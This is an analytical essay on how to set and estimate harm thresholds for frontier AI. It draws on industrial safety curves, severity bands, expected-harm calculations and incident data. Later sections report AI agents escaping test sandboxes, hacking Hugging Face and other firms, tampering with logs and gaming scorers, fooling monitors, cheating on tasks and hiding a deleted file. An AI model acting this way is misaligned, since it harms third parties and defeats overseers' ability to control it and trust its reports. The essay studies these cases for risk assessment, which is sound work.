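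Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, so it doesn't count as severe harm by their definition. CrowdStrike's update passes that threshold, so it is a strong counterexample if severe harm starts at a billion dollars. But it probably didn't "significantly harm humanity", Google DeepMind's phrase for severe harm. Whether the reviewers refuted the company's premise depends on how the company defines severe harm, and it never gave a definition.

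This is an argument against vague thresholds, and a single precise number would answer it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives another reason to want one: outsiders can see when a company weakens a limit it has stated explicitly. Anyone can notice if a company changes its threshold from 100 deaths to 1,000, but probably only its staff will know if it keeps the word "severe" and interprets it more loosely.

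### The need for a line that people can check

The strongest practical argument for a single threshold is that courts and companies have to make yes-or-no decisions, and a lawyer can't advise a client on how to comply with a curve that has no cutoff. California's legislators cared about this when they wrote the requirement for an annual review of which developers the law covers. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the Department of Technology must consider how simple each definition is to apply, whether developers can tell in advance that it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The same qualities would be useful in a harm threshold.

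A severity threshold is much easier to check after a disaster, when investigators can count the dead, than before one. When a developer says its new model has a negligible chance of killing 50 people, outsiders have to judge the developer's reasoning. So this defence works well for lawsuits and incident reports, but less well for the forecasts that make up most of a risk assessment.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that outsiders can check in advance, but it measures what a model can do, not how much harm follows. Extra safeguards would start once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network. They chose "more than zero" successes because any other rate, such as 5%, would need its own justification. No model completed the attack before 2026. That April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10. Even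 this simple threshold needs qualifications, because two successes in ten are statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and a model that fails every time might succeed with a larger computing budget.

Defenders also say that several thresholds would be as arbitrary as one. Nobody has shown that harm changes in kind at 50 deaths, and nobody could show it for 500 or 5,000. Kasirzadeh wants international working groups to justify such figures, since a company could otherwise argue for a higher death threshold to put its system in a safer class. With five thresholds, the groups would have to justify five figures. Cox's results also give reason for caution about adding thresholds, because risk matrices usually have several levels of severity and still rank hazards in the wrong order.

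But several arbitrary thresholds can be more informative than one, as long as assessors report the chance of passing each and don't combine those chances into a single colour. An official who had the figures for all three thresholds in the earlier example would see that System A looked worse only at 50 deaths, and that only System B could kill 1,000 people. The official still couldn't tell whether B's disaster would kill 1,000 people or a million. A fourth threshold at 100,000 deaths would help, but experts would have to estimate another probability with even less evidence.

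## Estimating harm across the whole severity scale

An assessor who keeps adding thresholds ends up with something close to an exceedance curve. Safety regulators already use such curves to judge chemical plants. Other assessors sort harms into broad bands, or multiply each possible harm by its probability and add the results.

### Limit lines in industrial safety

A frequency-fatality curve, or FN-curve, is an exceedance curve for deaths. For each number N, it shows how often accidents that kill N or more people are likely to happen. An analyst lists the possible accidents at a site, estimates the frequency and death toll of each, and adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the risk is too high if the site's curve rises above the line anywhere.

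Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave one point on such a line in its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works, is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A plant that could kill 50 people may therefore operate if the accident is unlikely enough. California's law also uses the number 50, but it doesn't specify how unlikely the harm has to be.

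A line also needs a slope, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (now withdrawn) used −1. On logarithmic axes, this means that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as frequent. The table compares this line with a steeper one through the same point.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −1 | Highest tolerable frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
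| 5 or more | 1 in 500 per year | 1 in 50 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 5,000 per year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 per year | 1 in 500,000 per year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 per year | 1 in 50 million per year |

With a slope of −1, accidents that kill 5 to 50 people contribute as many expected deaths as accidents that kill 50 to 500, about 0.023 a year each. A steeper line is stricter about large accidents than their death tolls alone would justify. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, it favours designs less able to kill many people at once. A regulator might want this because one accident with 500 deaths can overwhelm hospitals when 100 accidents with five deaths each would not. HSE once used a formula that gave large accidents extra weight, but came to prefer plain expected deaths after research questioned the weighting.

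Regulators can also express caution through how much they expect companies to spend. HSE set a second line about 100 times lower than the first and treated risks below it as broadly acceptable. Between the lines, a company had to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a measure that cost £8 million and would prevent one death had a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 5. One suggestion was to accept ratios of up to 10 where the risk was close to intolerable, though nobody had settled how the ratio should rise with the risk. HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions for the risk of multiple deaths alone, so in practice the line mostly guided inspectors' scrutiny.

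The figure of 1 in 5,000 came from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on them, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. AI differs even more from the installations at Canvey Island than those risks do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established standards usually have explicit methods for deciding what risk is tolerable, whereas AI companies rely on capability thresholds. To set a limit line for AI, a government would first have to decide how often it would accept an AI accident that killed 50 people.

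It would also need evidence about very rare events. HSE's line, if extended to a million deaths, would permit a frequency of 1 in 100 million per year. Both systems in the earlier comparison would exceed the line, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that a capable AI system was below it.

### Severity bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a method that asks for less precision. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each chain is. The AI version sorts the resulting harms into six bands:

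| Band | Deaths, from | Damage, from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The fourth dollar figure looks like a mistake. Bands 1, 2, 3 and 5 all use $10 million per death, which would make the fourth figure $400 billion.

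Assessors write a scenario, break it into steps and estimate the chance of each step. They then choose a severity band and a likelihood band for the outcome. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. One scenario can have several outcomes. For example, an AI-assisted attack on hospital computers might have a 1-in-50 chance of causing a "tragic" outcome and a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing a "severe" one. A grid turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Here the "tragic" outcome scores 5 and the "severe" one scores 4.

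With bands, an assessor doesn't have to choose between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 7,000 when the evidence is too weak to distinguish them. But the grid is a risk matrix and has the faults Cox found in such tables. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths scores 7, while a 1-in-2,000 chance of four million deaths scores 6, even though it has ten times as many expected deaths.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a single score loses critical information, so their workbook also produces a table of how many scenarios fall into each pair of bands, which gives a rough picture of the whole curve. The headline score is the highest risk level that any scenario reached, so that many mild scenarios can't dilute a dangerous one. But a system with fifty scenarios at level 7 gets the same headline score as a system with one.

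### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues calculate the harm that AI adds through cyberattacks with the multiplication described earlier, then scale it by how widely the company releases the model. With N for attempts per year, P for the chance of success and h for the harm per success, the formula for each type of attack is:

Added harm = exposure × [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

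Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They base this on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and on global cybersecurity spending. They then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, for example, they estimate 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion.

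They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 5,000 of these attempts and that 60% of them would succeed, which adds $12 billion in harm. Across all ten types, the added harm comes to the $67.9 billion mentioned earlier.

This total is smaller than the formula gives because it counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Making the same adjustment for every type of attack in which AI-assisted attempts succeed more often would raise the total to about $164 billion.

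The exposure factor is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. The next table shows the added harm per year for each kind of release.

| Release | Added harm if cybercrime costs $500 billion | Added harm if it costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
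| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Company's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). The limit would be 7% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

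Like the attack volumes and success rates, the exposure factors are Anterola and colleagues' own priors. Estimated harm from release to vetted customers stays under $1 billion because they assume that vetting cuts exposure to 0.1% for the least skilled attackers and 9% for the most skilled. They call these figures targets for an audit, not measurements. An auditor would have to find out how often criminals pass identity checks, steal accounts or get around a model's refusals. They are confident, however, that harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year whether they use the low or high estimate of cybercrime's cost.

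Even that conclusion depends little on the model's measured hacking ability. Most of the estimated harm comes from an assumption that AI adds 10% to 20% more phishing, fraudulent emails and other common attacks. The total would still be about $49.9 billion if the model never completed the simulated network attack. Perhaps for this reason, the researchers base their proposed triggers for safeguards on test results rather than these dollar figures.

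Anterola and colleagues use California's $1 billion only as a rough reference point, because their total is for a year and the law's figure is for a single incident. In their inputs, only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a whole country, cost more than $1 billion per success on average. The model adds about 0.0026 successes of these two types per year, or one every 380 years. Some attacks on software suppliers, which average $500 million, could also exceed $1 billion. The model looks 68 times too dangerous if the limit applies to a year's total, even though it adds few incidents that California would count as catastrophic.

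### Why the method gave no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried the same multiplication for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but stopped before reaching a result. Criminals attack computers every day, so researchers can check estimates for cyberattacks against records. Sophisticated biological attacks, by contrast, are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three inputs, but no record of past attacks could show whether they are right.

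Tests of AI models fill only part of the gap. The analysis divides an attack into six stages: planning, getting materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it as a weapon, delivering it and evading detection. Existing tests concentrate on planning and some of the knowledge needed for enhancement. Leading models score about 52% on one virology test, while experts score about 22%. Preparation and delivery depend more on equipment and hands-on skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them.

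Because the chance of a complete attack is the product of the chances of success at each stage, help can raise it most at the stages where attackers usually fail. If attackers already succeed at planning 80% of the time, even perfect advice on planning can raise the chance of a complete attack by only a quarter. If they succeed at delivery 1% of the time, help with delivery could in principle raise it a hundredfold. Assessors will also underestimate the risk if they consider only one route when attackers have several. For example, an attacker who has three independent ways to get a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 27% chance of getting it.

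Some studies look at whole attacks. A RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without the language models of the time. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, and the model may have detected the test and given less help than it could. According to Anterola and colleagues, no published study yet covers every stage of an attack, estimates each stage separately against a clear baseline, and has been accepted across companies.

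### When one probability decides the total

Leaving biological attacks out of a total treats their expected harm as zero, but including a guess at that harm can make the rest of the total negligible. Suppose a model slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills seven million people, about as many as the official toll of COVID-19. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per death, the pandemic's deaths would amount to a loss of about $99 trillion. The table adds this risk to the $67.9 billion from cybercrime.

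| Added chance of the pandemic per year | Expected harm from the pandemic | Total with cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $99 billion | $167 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $9.9 billion | $78 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $69 billion |

With no past attacks to count, an assessor has little basis for choosing between these rows. In the first row, a guess about the pandemic matters more than all the work on cybercrime, but in the last row it hardly matters.

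*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite in an ordinary safety assessment. Multiplying infinite severity by any probability above zero gives infinity, so the calculation could not distinguish a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity from one with a 10% chance.

Supporters of expected harm can answer that the calculation only exposes uncertainty that was already there. If the decision depends on whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, research money should go toward estimating that chance better. An assessor who uses a severity threshold has the same problem, because they still have to estimate the chance of passing it. This is a good answer as long as the assessor reports the pandemic separately, because someone who sees only "$78 billion" can't tell that an eighth of it is a guess.

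The total also leaves out disasters nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would repeat this regularly, moving events from the third group into the second.

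American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government questionnaire described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, 100 pounds of TNT and wind from the southwest. Insurers had to use these details to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues think the process can also calm exaggerated fears, since a frightening story may look much less likely once someone has to specify every step. But it can't show how many possible disasters nobody has imagined, so the resulting estimate could be far too low.

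### Who bears the harm

Expected harm is a total that doesn't depend on who suffers the losses. For example, two AI systems might each cause ten expected deaths a year. One spreads the risk evenly over ten million people, giving each a 1-in-a-million chance of dying. The other puts it all on 10,000 people who depend on a particular medical device, giving each a 1-in-1,000 chance.

HSE would treat these cases very differently. It regards a risk of 1 in a million per year as very low, but the device users' risk is ten times its limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* explains that only individual risk shows how a danger is distributed within a population. An assessor can therefore keep the calculation of expected harm and add a limit on the risk to any one person.

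Even individual risk can mislead if it is an average. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of dying from gas use each year. But some landlords skipped simple safety checks and left their tenants, often young people, in much greater danger. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. AI fraud that mostly robs elderly people could look similarly minor in a national total.

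Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that any rule for accepting risk may reflect an ethical view, which people rarely state. Limits on likelihood and severity mostly reflect a concern for overall welfare, but regulators can also account for fairness when setting them. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

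### Curves with ranges

A result can look precise even when its inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate of AI-assisted attacks on large companies at 60% from a simulated attack and at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. They used 60% and called the sevenfold gap an open question. With 8.4%, these attacks would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The researchers also postponed carrying ranges for all the inputs through the calculation, so their $67.9 billion estimate has no error bars.

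One remedy is to report several points on the exceedance curve, each with a range and the evidence behind it. Here is an invented example for one AI system:

| Deaths in a single incident | Chance per year | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2% to 5% | Records of similar incidents |
| 1,000 or more | 0.05% to 0.5% | Tests and expert judgement |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | Expert judgement alone |

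If the incident in the last row killed exactly a million people, it would account for between 0.1 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. An analyst who had to give one number could defend either the ordinary average of the two ends, about 500, or the geometric average, 10. But an official who saw only that number would not know that the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. The table shows this range, and also that the evidence about smaller incidents is much better.

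Regulators could compare each range with a limit line. The system passes at that level of harm if the whole range is below the line and fails if the whole range is above it. If the line falls within the range, the regulator must choose between waiting for better evidence and requiring safeguards in the meantime. A company could still choose optimistic inputs, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit gives it a reason to do so. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend that such limits inform decisions about AI systems but not determine them.

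## Whether smaller harms predict catastrophes

Estimates for the worst outcomes rest on expert judgement because there are almost no such outcomes to count. Smaller incidents could supply the missing data if their frequency helped predict the chance of a catastrophe. The case for treating intermediate harms as warning signs depends on this link. Researchers in other fields have looked for similar links for decades, with mixed results.

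### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that preventing enough small accidents would also prevent deaths.

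Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records are lost. Even a correct ratio wouldn't show that reducing minor accidents prevents deaths. Suppose a warehouse has 290 cut fingers and ten forklift collisions a year, and only the collisions can kill. Better gloves could eliminate 290 of the 300 accidents without preventing any deaths.

Later tests have had conflicting results. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 establishments in US mining and found that those with more injuries were also more likely to have a death. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found the opposite in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991, where the correlation between accident rates and death rates was −0.82. In the United States, recorded injuries and illnesses in private firms fell from 3.9 per 100 workers in 2008 to 2.7 in 2022, while the death rate for all workers was 3.7 per 100,000 in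 both years (Bureau of Labor Statistics).

Part of the explanation may be that firms don't report every injury. A site that hides its small accidents can have an excellent record and still be dangerous. But small and large accidents can also have different causes. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the causes of minor injuries such as sprained ankles had little to do with the pressure in the well. On the day in 2010 when the rig exploded and killed 11 people, visiting managers were on board to praise the crew for seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

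So the triangle seems to work best when the small accidents could have become the large one. A count of chatbot frauds is therefore unlikely to predict an engineered pandemic, though it might predict a larger fraud.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a better method, which assesses each small event individually. Since 1979, analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme have read reports of things that went wrong at reactors, then used a model of the plant to calculate how likely the remaining defences were to fail too.

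Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside electricity. The plant's backup generators have a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and if they fail, its emergency cooling system has a 1-in-50 chance of failing too. The storm hurts nobody, but it creates a 1-in-5,000 chance of core damage. The programme counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

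Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated that each reactor had between a 1 in 590 and a 1 in 220 chance of severe core damage per year, whereas a 1975 federal study had put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000. The Three Mile Island accident fits the higher estimate much better, but it is weak confirmation because it happened during the period they studied.

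In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated a 6-in-1,000 chance of core damage.

This is good evidence that precursor events can inform estimates of disasters, but such estimates depend on a model of the plant. Engineers know which defences remain and have tested many of them separately. AI companies know some of their defences equally well, such as whether a test computer is connected to the internet. They know much less about what an AI agent would do once those defences failed.

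### Extrapolating with a power law

Where no such model exists, statisticians can extend the pattern of smaller events to larger ones. The usual tool is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a level of harm falls as the harm raised to the power −*a*. Among events that kill at least 50 people, the share that kill at least a million is then:

(50 ÷ 1,000,000)^*a* = (1 ÷ 20,000)^*a*

The answer depends enormously on *a*:

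| *a* | Share of events above 50 deaths that also exceed a million |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 141 |
| 0.75 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1.4 | About 1 in a million |

Suppose AI caused an event with at least 50 deaths once every ten years. If *a* were 1, an event with at least a million deaths would happen about once in 200,000 years. If *a* were 0.5, it would happen about once in 1,400 years.

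Analysts estimate *a* from past events, and the estimate is imprecise when there are few of them. With 25 events and a best estimate of 0.75, the 95% range for *a* runs from about 0.46 to 1.04. Among events that kill at least 50 people, the share that kill more than a million could then be anything from 1 in 90 to 1 in 31,000. An assessor would struggle to find even 25 AI events that killed 50 people.

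The method works better with more data. Clauset and Woodard (2013) used 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate an 11% to 35% chance that at least one would be as deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001. The largest attack was therefore not extremely unlikely given the pattern of smaller ones, though the top of the estimated range was still about three times the bottom, even with that much data.

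A power law can fail completely if large events come from a different process. For example, we can't learn whether a model can help someone spread a pathogen by counting stolen passwords. A power law can also fail if the process changes during data collection, and AI agents have improved so fast that incidents from 2024 mostly involved much weaker systems. A curve that fits disasters with up to 1,000 deaths may not fit those with 100,000, because governments would respond quite differently to the larger ones.

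### What AI incident databases contain

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which supplies the reports behind MIT's tracker. The database depends on voluntary submissions from the public and experts, so a rise in entries could mean more harm or just more people paying attention. MIT says its language model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the "Negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant type, and one incident can appear under several types, so adding up the categories to draw a triangle like Heinrich's would produce a misleading shape.

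Some collections also include harms that haven't happened. An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of a risk report. Such an entry may be useful to a journalist looking for warnings, but it would distort a count of harms.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. Nobody has verified them, and a language model sorted them by severity:

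| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The reports include only 12 cases of negligible harm for each severe one, whereas Heinrich's ratio was 300 accidents without injury for each major injury. AI agents' mistakes might really be severe that often, but it's more likely that people seldom post about mistakes that did them no harm.

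Such gaps can badly distort an extrapolation. Suppose 1,000 incidents actually cost at least $1 million, and ten of them cost at least $100 million. That fits a power law with *a* = 1. If the database has all the large incidents but only about a tenth of the small ones, *a* will appear to be 0.5. An analyst would then expect 1 in 100 of the $100 million incidents to reach $1 trillion, when the true figure would be 1 in 10,000.

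Databases also can't include incidents that nobody has noticed. In the summer of 2026, several of these came to light.

### The agent intrusions of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving exercises in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a hack that agents coordinated over several days on a message board they were not allowed to have.

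According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym exercise within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

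This is some of the strongest evidence that minor misbehaviour can grow into something worse. Cheating on a test hurts nobody, but here it led the agents to attack another company within a week, and they didn't need a new goal to do so.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins, each at a different organisation. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed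 anything.

The incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. BTW Media warns against treating this as a failure rate of 1 in 23,500, because the runs used different models and settings and offered different opportunities to reach the internet. If a model had no vulnerable target within reach, an assessor can learn little from the run about what it would have done with one.

For its later assessment, Anthropic searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and confirmed a fourth incident, from January. In July the company had thought the problem was mostly operational, since the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding this and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It had also been somewhat reassured by an internal research model that stopped when it realised its target was real. But when researchers restarted that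 model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack more than half the time.

That experiment is close to what nuclear analysts do, because the researchers took an incident that ended harmlessly and asked how often it would have ended worse. Anthropic also checked which of its other defences would have worked. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents, and the filters for its coding product would have blocked two. One set of monitors, which checked models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

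Smaller incidents correctly indicated the type of failure in these larger ones but not its severity, which assessors need to know to apply a severity threshold. Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both problems. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's processes for users' passwords. Yet the company's tests before release did not show that the problems were this severe.

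The incidents are also far below any catastrophic threshold in use. They show that cheating can lead to hacking, but nobody has yet observed how often hacking by AI agents leads to mass deaths.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

In April 2026, Anthropic said it had seen models willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not believe this meant a significantly higher risk of significantly harmful actions. It rated the overall risk "very low", but higher than for previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low".

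The August report divides misalignment into problems Anthropic knows about and problems it doesn't. It splits the unknown problems into those that would appear in many situations and those that would appear in only a few. For each group, as thezvi explains, risk is the chance that the problem exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

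Known problems certainly exist, so Anthropic argues that they do little catastrophic harm. It argues that it would probably have seen any unknown problems that appear in many situations by now. It is less confident about problems that appear only in rare situations, but expects its monitoring to catch many of them before they cause a catastrophe.

Much of this depends on the claim that models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. If they are good at it, a lack of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence that there is little sabotage, and thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would then fail.

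Multiplying the three factors gave Anthropic a result of "very low", but it chose "low" because the summer's events had made it less certain of its argument. It didn't calculate how much more likely a few break-ins made a catastrophe. Using small incidents this way seems sensible when nobody knows how they relate to the chance of a catastrophe. But the size of the change is left to judgement, and another company could look at the same incidents and keep its rating the same.

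Anthropic published the rating in mid-August, before it finished the reassessment that found the models' behaviour more worrying than it had first thought.

A rating can change without an incident. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse after the company disclosed that one of its filters had had a gap for 11 months. This was like finding the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid, because the gap made an attack easier whether or not anyone had tried one.

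### Cheating rates and a heart drug trial

Another problem is that companies can respond to misbehaviour by training it away, and a measure that predicts disaster can still be a bad thing to optimise.

Medicine has a famous example. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced, then assigned them at random to continue on a drug or take a placebo. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

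| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the intermediate measure, but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats were a warning sign, but the drugs could also trigger deadlier heart rhythms.

The cheating rate in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, may be AI's closest equivalent to a count of irregular heartbeats. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

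| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models mean little, since the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is real. Gray Swan lists the test under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks. A headline by Cawley (2026) quotes the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks "points to larger problems" where the stakes are higher.

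Some experimental evidence supports that view. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood taught a model ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but this also led it to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so its improvement on the easier tests was falsely reassuring.

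A lower rate of cheating can also mislead if the type of cheating changes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three sets of instructions. Strict warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after a warning. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. An assessor who saw only the total would report a large improvement, even though breaking into the infrastructure is more like the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack.

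The measured rate of cheating also depends on who measures it. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts made without a warning, while the US standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. The two percentages have different denominators, but that can't explain a gap this large.

To find out whether cheating rates predict serious misbehaviour, researchers would have to measure both in many of the same models, and so far few models have both measurements. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Opus 5 about 30%. Opus 5 also has a cheating rate, but one model can't show a correlation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned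 attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It would be useful to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely cheats on ordinary tasks, also makes fewer of these attacks.

### Accidents and misuse

The link between small and large harms is probably strongest for accidents. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents described earlier both began with faulty code that the company had failed to catch, and the harm differed in size mainly because of where the code ran. If AI agents often make small mistakes of this kind, one of them will eventually make such a mistake on a more important system. Also, nobody is deliberately keeping the early accidents small. Counting these mistakes is therefore useful even to an assessor who cares only about catastrophes, provided the mistakes counted are of a type that could cause much greater harm.

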